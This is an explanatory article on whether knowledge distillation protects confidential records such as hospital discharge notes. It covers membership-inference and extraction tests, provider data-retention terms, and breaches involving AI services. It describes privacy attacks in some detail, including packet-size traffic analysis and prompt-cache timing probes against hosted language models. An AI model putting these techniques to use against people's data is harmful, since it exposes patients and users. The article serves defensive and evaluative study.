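# Privacy leakage when confidential data is passed through pre-trained teacher models, and whether distillation reduces it

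## Teacher models, student models and the ways a confidential record enters them

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning method that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. An organisation that holds confidential records can have a large pre-trained model label, summarise or rewrite some of them, train a small model on the results, and run the small model on its own computers. Researchers have also proposed distillation as a privacy measure, reasoning that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs should retain less of the original data. Whether it does depends largely on where in the process the records enter.

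Suppose a hospital has one million discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. It wants to sort them into "urgent" (someone should contact the patient soon) and "routine", but its staff don't have time to label enough notes by hand to train a model. The hospital is considering a hosted teacher, a large model that runs on its provider's computers. The teacher would label 10,000 notes, and the hospital would train its own small model on those labels and use it for the sorting.

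*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine trained a small model to find names, dates and other identifiers in clinical notes so that software could replace them. The team refined a prompt on a small sample of notes, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher to mark the identifiers in about 13,000 more, and trained a student model of 184 million parameters on those marks. They wanted a small model because a large one is expensive to run across a hospital's archive, and because hospital rules restrict sending patient information to cloud services. The student runs on an ordinary workstation, but its recall (the share of true identifiers that a model finds), averaged over nine categories, was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the teacher.

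The project was meant to keep patient text inside the hospital but had to send some of it out, as Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) acknowledge in a companion paper, *TIDE 2.0*. The 13,000 notes still contained identifiers when the project sent them to the teacher through a cloud service, under the kind of contract that US health-privacy law requires of vendors who handle patient data. No other step in the study sent identified text outside Stanford's systems.

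### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil a model, the hospital chooses a set of inputs (the transfer set), queries the teacher on each one, stores the outputs, and trains the student on the input-output pairs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators on compressing many models into one. The paper points out that the transfer set can consist entirely of unlabelled data or can be the teacher's own training data. This choice matters a lot for privacy because the transfer set may contain the confidential records.

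Suppose the teacher is given one discharge note and assigns a probability of 80% to "urgent" and 20% to "routine". In soft distillation, the student trains to match both numbers. In hard distillation, it trains only on the label "urgent", which is equivalent to a probability of 100%.

The usual loss for soft distillation, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's:

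$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_i p_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(i)}{p_{\text{student}}(i)}$$

This loss is the sum, over every possible output $i$, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the student gives the note 60% urgent and 40% routine, the loss is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$, and it reaches zero when the student also gives 80% and 20%. With the hard label, the loss is instead minus the logarithm of the student's probability for "urgent". This is 0.51 at 60% and 0.22 at 80%, so training keeps pushing the student towards 100%, although the teacher gave only 80%.

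Hinton and colleagues added a refinement, the temperature $T$. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each output and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally $T$ is 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that 80/20 becomes roughly 67/33 at $T=2$, and small probabilities count for more in the loss. Both models use the raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. This helps because the teacher's small probabilities contain information about how it generalises. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the one it gives to a carrot. In the 2015 experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained on its own, made 146. The smaller network made only 74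 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

At each position in its output, a teacher that writes text assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Soft distillation applies the same loss at each position, while hard distillation trains the student on the teacher's text. The hospital often cannot choose between them. The cloud service in the Stanford project returned the identifiers the teacher had found but no probabilities, so Posada and colleagues had to use hard distillation.

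### Exposure to the provider and exposure through the student

When the hospital sends a note to a hosted teacher, the provider receives it before any student exists, and nothing the hospital later does in training can reverse that. The patient's protection then depends on the contract, how the provider handles the data, and what the hospital removed from the note before sending it. If the hospital runs the teacher on its own machines, it avoids this exposure.

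The other exposure comes through the finished student. Training adjusts the student's parameters to fit particular records, so someone who can query or download the student may be able to infer something about one of them. That person could be a member of the hospital's staff or, if the hospital publishes the model, anyone. A record can also leak without hostile intent. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hospital buys a note-writing model that a vendor has tuned on old discharge summaries with the identifiers left in. A clinician types the start of a follow-up instruction for one patient and accepts the model's suggested ending, which contains another patient's name and a doctor's telephone number. The case is hypothetical, but it is well documented that models can complete text with a line from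 their training data.

The two exposures vary independently. A hospital that runs its own teacher can still publish a student that leaks confidential data. A student may also leak nothing even though 10,000 notes used to train it are now on a provider's servers. The Stanford project addressed the provider risk by contract but did not measure leakage from the student. Posada and colleagues released the student to approved researchers, and state that they did not test it for membership inference or memorised identifiers.

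### Where the records enter

In the hospital's plan, the confidential notes are the transfer set, so the student trains directly on them, using the teacher's labels. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) call this the "Private Student" setting in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, a study of how well distillation hides training data. They observe that it involves no data minimisation, since the student processes every confidential record. Distillation changes only the labels on those records. If the teacher is hosted, the notes are also exposed to the provider.

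A hospital could instead give the confidential material to the teacher alone. Suppose it writes a short case description for each patient with the sensitive details left out, gives the student only the description, and gives the teacher the description together with the full note. The full note is then privileged information. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, study this design in combination with on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token of that answer. With $x$ for the description, $r$ for the privileged material and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ for what the student has written so far, the loss at token $t$ is

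$$\mathcal{L}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_\theta$ the student's. The material $r$ appears only on the teacher's side. It still shapes every probability that the student trains to match, which is why leaving it out of the student's input does not settle the matter. This design also needs a teacher that returns token probabilities, so a service that returns only finished text will not do.

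The remaining possibility is that the teacher trains on the confidential records and the student learns from other data. The hospital might train a large model on its million notes, keep that model private, and use it to label published case reports. The student would then train only on the labelled reports. Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Private Teacher" setting, and researchers have most often proposed distillation as a defence in this setting. According to *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), such proposals assume that passing knowledge through a public dataset should protect the teacher's private training data.

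A student model can learn about data it never received. In their 2015 digit experiments, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the transfer set. After they corrected a single parameter (the student's built-in tendency to favour or avoid the answer "3"), the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits had carried enough information about 3s to make this possible. The result does not show that individual records, such as one patient's note, can reach a student in the same way, because a digit class is a general pattern with thousands of examples behind it.

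These arrangements can overlap. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) train the teacher on a dataset and then distil the student on the same dataset, so each record can reach the student both directly and through the teacher.

### Measuring what a student reveals

Membership inference means working out whether a known record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it is low. This can wrongly flag records that were not in the training set but are easy to predict. Stronger attacks therefore use reference models, which the attacker trains in a similar way to the target, some with the record and some without it. If the target's loss on the record resembles that of the models trained with it, and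 not that of the models trained without it, the record was probably a member.

Membership inference can breach privacy even though the attacker must already hold the record, because membership reveals what the records in the training set have in common. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which brought the attack to machine learning, gives the example of a model associated with a disease: knowing that a patient's record helped train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same point about a study of patients with a rare disease. The sensitivity of membership therefore depends on how the hospital picks its 10,000 notes. Membership reveals a diagnosis if the notes come from its HIV clinic, but reveals very little to an attacker who already has the note if they are drawn at random from all discharges.

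Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that the field overrates the threat. What an attacker knows about a person will usually fit several people, so the attacker cannot be sure that the matching record belongs to the target. Certainty would require a training set covering the whole population, and then membership would not be secret. The argument is strong for the data they review, such as census-style tables and public image collections, but it seems weaker for a full discharge note, which will rarely fit two patients. They also accept that membership can expose a "confidential context" shared by everyone in the dataset, as it would for the HIV clinic. A narrower version of the objection still holds there, because an attacker whose note already mentions HIV learns nothing new. The patients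 at risk are those whose attacker holds a note about something else, such as a broken wrist, that the clinic included in its training set.

Two numbers commonly summarise how well such an attack works. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of members that the attack identifies when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members.

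Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain why an average such as AUROC is not enough to judge an attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone, but the first fully exposes a few people and the second is useless. On an image classifier the team trained, the simple loss attack was 60% accurate but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting results at that rate or lower, though Lu and colleagues, among others, use 1%.

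Even a 1% false-positive rate can mislead, because members are usually rare. Jebreel and colleagues give the relevant formula, where $p$ is the share of members among the records that the attacker might test, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attacker has the hospital's whole archive and wants to know which notes are among the 10,000, so $p$ is 1%. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1,000 members and 9,900 non-members, so only about 9% of the notes it flags are members. Research evaluations typically use equal numbers of members and non-members (Lu and colleagues use 512 of each), which makes the same attack look far more reliable. However, an attacker who has some outside reason to suspect that a particular patient's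 notes are among the 10,000 starts from a much higher $p$.

Extraction, the more obvious kind of leak, means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Borkar and colleagues use a common strict test. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a training example and count the example as memorised only if the model's most likely continuation matches the next 50 tokens exactly. If the hospital's student can output only "urgent" or "routine", it cannot reproduce a note, so membership inference is the main concern. If a student writes summaries, both extraction and membership inference are concerns.

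*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found that exact matching can miss what matters to a patient. The researchers continued training a language model on 378,035 clinical notes from 26,948 patients, then prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice, the sort of detail an appointment reminder contains. Of the model's outputs, 95.9% contained verbatim training text, but 36% of the matching tokens were template phrases, such as standard lists of symptoms a patient does not have, which reveal little about anyone. So the researchers also checked whether the outputs disclosed a diagnosis in any wording. The outputs separated patients with HIV from patients without it at an AUROC of 0.82, but did no better than chance when the prompt held only public facts such as age and occupation. The model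 trained directly on the notes, without distillation, and the researchers deliberately chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so these figures are closer to a worst case for clinical text than to a forecast for the hospital's student.

All of these tests depend on the skill of whoever runs them, whereas differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from what a computation releases.

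## What happens to a record sent to a hosted model

Membership tests and differential privacy concern what a finished student model leaks, not what the provider receives. The type of account a hospital uses mainly determines who can read a note it sends, and for how long. The rules also keep changing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic revised theirs during 2026.

### Personal accounts, business accounts and programming interfaces

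Suppose a doctor pastes a discharge note into a personal ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat stays in the account until the doctor deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. If the doctor uploaded the note as a file, the account may keep a separate copy after the chat is deleted. OpenAI may also train its models on the chat unless the doctor has opted out. Even after opting out, a user who rates a reply with a thumbs up or down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

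Anthropic's terms for personal accounts also depend on whether the user allows training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of June 2026, the company removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but could keep chats for up to five years, in de-identified form, if the user had let it train on them.

Human reviewers read some of the chats in Google's consumer Gemini app. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a chat that has been reviewed can be kept for up to three years even if the user deletes it, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers, but if a doctor submits a patient note, this hides only the doctor's identity and leaves the patient's name in the text.

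Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on chats from the hospital's business account unless the hospital agrees. Copies still accumulate because staff can save and reopen conversations. According to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic keeps chats until someone deletes them and for up to 30 days afterwards, as it does for personal accounts. Since May 2026, an employer's ChatGPT workspace administrators have also been able to view and export any user's conversations, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, which tracks changes to OpenAI's terms.

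To label 10,000 notes, the hospital would more likely use an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send each note and collect the reply. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Its Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Anthropic's position is less clear. On a June 2026 help page, it promised to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its more recent *API and data retention*, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models.

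Google offers similar models through two services with different rules for keeping prompts. As of February 2026, the developer version of the Gemini API kept every prompt and reply for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On its enterprise cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only when an automated classifier flags something suspicious. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days, and by default it exempts customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

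| Service | How long the provider keeps a note by default | Training on the note |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic, personal Claude | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it |
| Google, personal Gemini | 18 months; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it | Yes, while the activity setting is on |
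| Anthropic, Claude for Work | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Only with permission |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer for some features | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic, API | Not kept, except 30 days for the most capable models | Only with permission |
| Google, Gemini developer API | 55 days | Not from these logs |
| Google, enterprise cloud platform | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | Not from these logs |

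### Intermediaries and the encrypted connection

Many organisations use a model through a cloud company instead of its developer, and this can change who holds the note. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor and Amazon's retention rules apply. If it uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the processor, despite the AWS name.

A zero-retention agreement with a model's developer may not apply either when the model is used through another company's cloud. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google logs prompts and replies to OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days by default, even if the customer has such an agreement with OpenAI. For Claude Fable 5, Google tells customers they must enable sharing of retained data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states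 that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic examines the data there, but a hospital would want its contract to specify whether that is the case.

TLS, the standard web encryption protocol, protects the note on its way to the provider from anyone watching the network. The protection ends at the first machine that holds the key, and that machine may not belong to the model's developer. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses.

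### Caches, logs and human reviewers

The model works on the decrypted text. While processing a prompt, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for each token. Providers often keep these numbers in a prompt cache so that they don't have to recompute them when a later prompt has the same beginning. The hospital would benefit from this because its 10,000 requests would all start with the same labelling instructions.

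OpenAI may keep the cached numbers on its servers for up to 24 hours. Google has the same limit and, for some models, writes the numbers to encrypted storage when memory runs out, though customers can turn this off. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them soon after the cache entry expires. The provider computes these numbers from the note, so a hospital policy against storing patient data elsewhere would have to address them, even though they are not readable text.

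Anthropic also caches, for up to 24 hours, any template the customer supplies for the reply's format, and it does not give these templates the protections it applies to health data. A template that listed patients' names as permitted answers, rather than harmless labels such as "urgent" and "routine", would put those names in the less protected cache.

The abuse log is probably where a person at the provider is most likely to read the note. Automated classifiers scan the traffic, and staff may examine what the classifiers flag. A discharge note about an overdose or an assault could plausibly be flagged, though the providers' terms don't state how often this happens. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as limiting access to stored API data to specialised contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. For data retained from its most capable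 models, Anthropic allows access only to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

After a file is removed from a ChatGPT library, OpenAI's backups may keep a copy for up to 30 more days. Legal obligations can extend any of these periods, as they did when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data in its dispute with the New York Times.

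### What a zero-retention agreement leaves out

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider agrees not to keep prompts or replies once it has answered. The provider has to approve each customer's application. For the hospital's notes, this would cut the exposure from weeks to roughly the processing time, plus any caching. Zero retention is probably the most useful term a hospital can negotiate with a hosted provider, but it has several gaps.

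In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Its reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of small variations on a forbidden prompt. Customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic responded in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced an arrangement that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data there and sends any alerts to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text.

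OpenAI had previewed a similar system a month earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of an alert but not the content. In both designs, a log of the notes still exists, and the hospital now has to protect it.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

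Anthropic and OpenAI can keep flagged material even while an agreement is in force. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers in any case. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. This could affect a hospital that sends clinical photographs of children.

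Some gaps depend on the customer's own settings. On Google's platform, zero retention requires the customer to turn off certain kinds of storage and avoid some features. If the hospital lets the model consult Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries and context for up to three days. If it lets the model use Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and outputs for 30 days.

Anthropic's contract under US health-privacy law requires encryption, access controls and audit records but allows the company to retain data under those safeguards. The Stanford project's use of this type of contract therefore doesn't by itself mean that the provider kept no data.

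### Services that need to store the notes

The API features that seem most convenient for distillation are often not covered by zero retention. A batch service, for example, accepts thousands of requests as one job and returns the results later, so it has to store the data until then. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days, and OpenAI keeps it until the customer deletes it, in addition to the 30-day abuse log.

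Anthropic's API rejects a batch job if the customer has set up its account for US health data. If the customer has the company's older type of zero-retention agreement, the API accepts the job, but the agreement doesn't cover the notes. Under the older agreement, an engineer at the hospital could therefore cause all 10,000 notes to be stored for a month by choosing the wrong function, and would see no error message.

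Fine-tuning services, which train a provider's model further on a customer's examples, have the same problem. OpenAI stores the uploaded files and the fine-tuning job until the customer deletes them, and neither feature is eligible for zero retention. If the hospital trained its student this way, it would send the notes out once for labelling and again, with their labels, for training. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google could keep tuning data for as long as the tuned model existed and would delete both together.

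A managed distillation service that trains the student on replies saved by the provider would need the storage that a zero-retention agreement turns off. OpenAI treats the storage setting as off for customers with such an agreement, even if a request sets it to on. But distillation itself doesn't require the provider to store anything. The hospital can send notes through the ordinary interface, save the labels itself and train the student on its own computers, though this is less convenient.

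### How later training could bring a record back

If a provider trains on the doctor's chat, its model may memorise part of the note, just as a student can. If another user then types something close to the note's opening, such as the same name and date of birth, the model might continue with the patient's diagnosis, even if the provider has since deleted the original chat. Anthropic acknowledges that a deleted chat remains in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

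Experiments support the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it happens in commercial chatbots. The medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained could reveal HIV diagnoses, but they had trained it on an average of 14 notes per patient and little other text. A provider would mix one doctor's chat into a far larger body of text, and OpenAI states that it tries to reduce the personal information in its data before training. Both differences should make a leak less likely, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

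An apparent leak in a chatbot's answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have invented a plausible patient or the text may have come from a public website. Convincing evidence would need a distinctive record that existed only in one user's chats, such as a fictional patient that a tester planted, and later appeared in an answer to someone else.

For API and business customers, whether a record is used for training depends mostly on whether anyone has opted in. OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs, outputs and fine-tuning data for training, and an organisation's administrators control the setting. A hospital should check this setting before sending any notes.

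### Reading the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who cannot decrypt the traffic may still learn what a conversation is about. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the content of each packet but not its size, because the common ciphers preserve length:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

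where $C$ is a small constant. An observer on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the internet provider, therefore sees a sequence of packet sizes and of gaps between packets. Replies on the same topic tend to have similar sequences.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise a topic from these sequences alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the recorded traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of training. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and, by their account, about 50% for random guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score for any model was 71%.

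The target topic was common in this test, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the classifier's results for a setting with one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% (no false alarms) when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations.

That projection is less reliable than it sounds. For four of those models, precision drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the targets, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce. The "100%" therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would usually go unnoticed in such a sample, but it would cut precision to about 17% when the classifier catches a fifth of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. They also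 point out that an attacker with more training data, or with several conversations from the same person, could do better than they did.

OpenAI and then Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each streamed piece of a reply, which disguises the tokens' size. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that Mistral introduced a similar measure and that xAI also deployed protections. In the paper's tests, padding lowered the classifier's score on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. On OpenAI's version, sending five tokens at a time or inserting fake packets lowered the score by about as much.

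Microsoft considers that its fix leaves no practical risk, which seems at odds with a score of 92.9%. The main experiment partly explains this. The same model scored 93.4% there without padding, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when the classifier had to catch a tenth of the targets. Precision was still 100% for the most recognisable twentieth, so Microsoft's claim may be somewhat too strong. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

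This attack poses little risk to the hospital's labelling job, because all 10,000 conversations have the same predictable topic. A clinician who asks a chatbot about one patient's rare condition over public Wi-Fi is more exposed. Microsoft suggests turning off streaming or using a virtual private network.

Packet sizes could still reveal the labels. "Urgent" has six letters and "routine" has seven, so if everything else in the reply had a fixed length, the encrypted reply would be one byte longer for a routine patient. The observer wouldn't know which patient it was. The hospital could prevent this leak by using labels of equal length.

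### Testing guesses against a shared cache

The prompt cache creates another leak, which McDonald and Bar Or describe, citing earlier work by Zheng and colleagues. A prompt whose beginning is already in the cache gets a faster reply. An attacker whose requests run on the same server can send a guess, such as a patient's name followed by a diagnosis, and time the response. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. Some services also reuse work for prompts with a similar meaning, so a guess there doesn't have to match word for word.

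McDonald and Bar Or give no success rate for this attack, but the way caching works suggests some limits. Where the cache requires an exact match from the first token, the attacker would have to reproduce the hospital's labelling instructions before reaching any patient information. The attacker would also have to guess before the cache entry expired, which normally happens within a day.

Separating customers' caches stops outsiders from using the attack. Google does this by restricting each cache to a single customer project. Two hospital departments that share a project would still share a cache, so the hospital could give the labelling job its own project. It could also start every prompt with a random string, which would prevent exact matches but slow replies. McDonald and Bar Or similarly inserted extra spaces into their questions to keep caching from distorting their measurements.

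## Documented cases of confidential records exposed through AI services

Most publicly documented exposures had simpler causes than cache-timing attacks. Staff pasted records into tools their employers had not approved, or an AI company left its storage unsecured or was hacked. Other conversations became public through share links, and a US court has required OpenAI to keep, and later hand over, user chats.

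News coverage often uses "leak" for two different kinds of exposure. In one, a hospital employee pastes a note about a patient into an unapproved chatbot, which gives the note to a company that had no right to it. That may be a legal breach even if nobody at the company ever reads the note. In the other, a hacker copies the note or a search engine lists it, so it reaches strangers, which is much worse for the patient.

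### Uploads by staff

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news article, gives the details. The file was a spreadsheet of admissions and treatment between May and September, which may have included names, medical record numbers, departments and medications but had no Social Security or financial account numbers. The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, conversation and file, and asked the AI company to delete the data too. It is not known whether anyone at the company read the file, and there is no report of misuse. The hospital offered the patients a year of credit monitoring, which seems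 a poor fit because a credit report wouldn't show that a medication list had been disclosed.

In a similar case, Loma Linda University Health (2026), a hospital group in California, disclosed that a file was mistakenly uploaded to an outside AI platform in May 2026, during a study that its ethics board had approved. The file may have contained a medical record number, a date of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. The group asked for the data to be deleted.

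The best-documented case of a worker uploading confidential records to an AI service comes from Australia. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, a temporary worker at the state agency uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information about people in a housing programme. In October 2025 the agency estimated that the breach affected up to 3,000 people, and forensic analysts later confirmed that it affected 2,031.

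The NSW Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained the data, and it believes the risk of misuse is low. It bases this partly on monitoring of the internet and the dark web, which can reveal a published copy but not whether someone at OpenAI read the file or whether the file was used in training. The agency's public breach register lists the period for which the information was available as "ongoing", so the agency apparently could not confirm that every copy was gone.

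In an early and much-cited case, the Korean press reported in 2023 that engineers in Samsung's semiconductor division had pasted source code into ChatGPT twice and the transcript of an internal meeting once, all within about three weeks of the division allowing the tool. Samsung then banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. The material reached OpenAI, but nobody has shown that a competitor obtained it.

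### Open storage and a fault that mixed up users

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files in a storage folder that anyone on the internet could open. The folder belonged to 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included documents that customers seemed to have uploaded for private analysis and more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers found no sign that anyone malicious had downloaded it.

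Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The chatbot's users had probably never heard of 302.ai. A strict contract between the manufacturer and OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented the exposure, because the exposed copies were the intermediary's own.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database that anyone could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. It is unknown whether anyone else had found it before Wiz did.

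In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. ChatGPT's servers fetched user data over a pool of shared connections. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay on the connection and go to the next person whose request used it. According to OpenAI, some users saw the titles of other people's chats and possibly the first message of a new chat. The fault may also have shown other users the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The language model did not cause the leak, but to a user, a stranger's text appearing in ChatGPT would have looked much like a model repeating something it had memorised.

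### Break-ins at companies that host models

The case closest to the hospital's labelling plan involves Notion, which makes workplace note-taking software. Notion used Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to classify customers' chats with Notion's AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that attackers may have obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), an article in a German trade publication.

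On October 23, attackers targeted a cloud supplier that ran development machines for Fireworks. A day later they reached those machines and took datasets, passwords and keys belonging to some of Fireworks' customers. Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only synthetic test chats. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks on November 3 and deleted everything it had there on November 4. Fireworks did not warn until November 6 that the attackers might also have customer data, and the deletion came too late to protect anything already taken.

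Most of the transcripts weren't labeled with the writer's identity, but this offers less protection when the text itself names someone, such as a patient. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed. Nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used the chats. Fireworks connects the attack with a group that resells stolen access to language models, so the attackers may have been more interested in the keys.

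Zero retention would probably have protected Notion's chats if Fireworks had honoured it. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) summarises two other incidents from 2026. At Together AI, another hosting company, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, which someone used to download saved samples of customers' prompts and search them for passwords. Zero retention would have prevented the download, because there would have been no saved prompts. It would not have helped at Phala, where an attacker took over a server and, from October 21 to November 8, could read requests while the model was processing them.

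### Secrets planted in two million prompts

The strongest evidence that strangers use what they find in prompts comes from an experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and working credentials that existed nowhere else, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew that a person or program had read that prompt.

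Dragos found attackers inside three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the hosting company had rejected before they reached a model, so the attackers must have been reading traffic as it arrived. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the attackers tried some of the stolen keys within hours, and the planted keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's cloud. Real customers' prompts were passing through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

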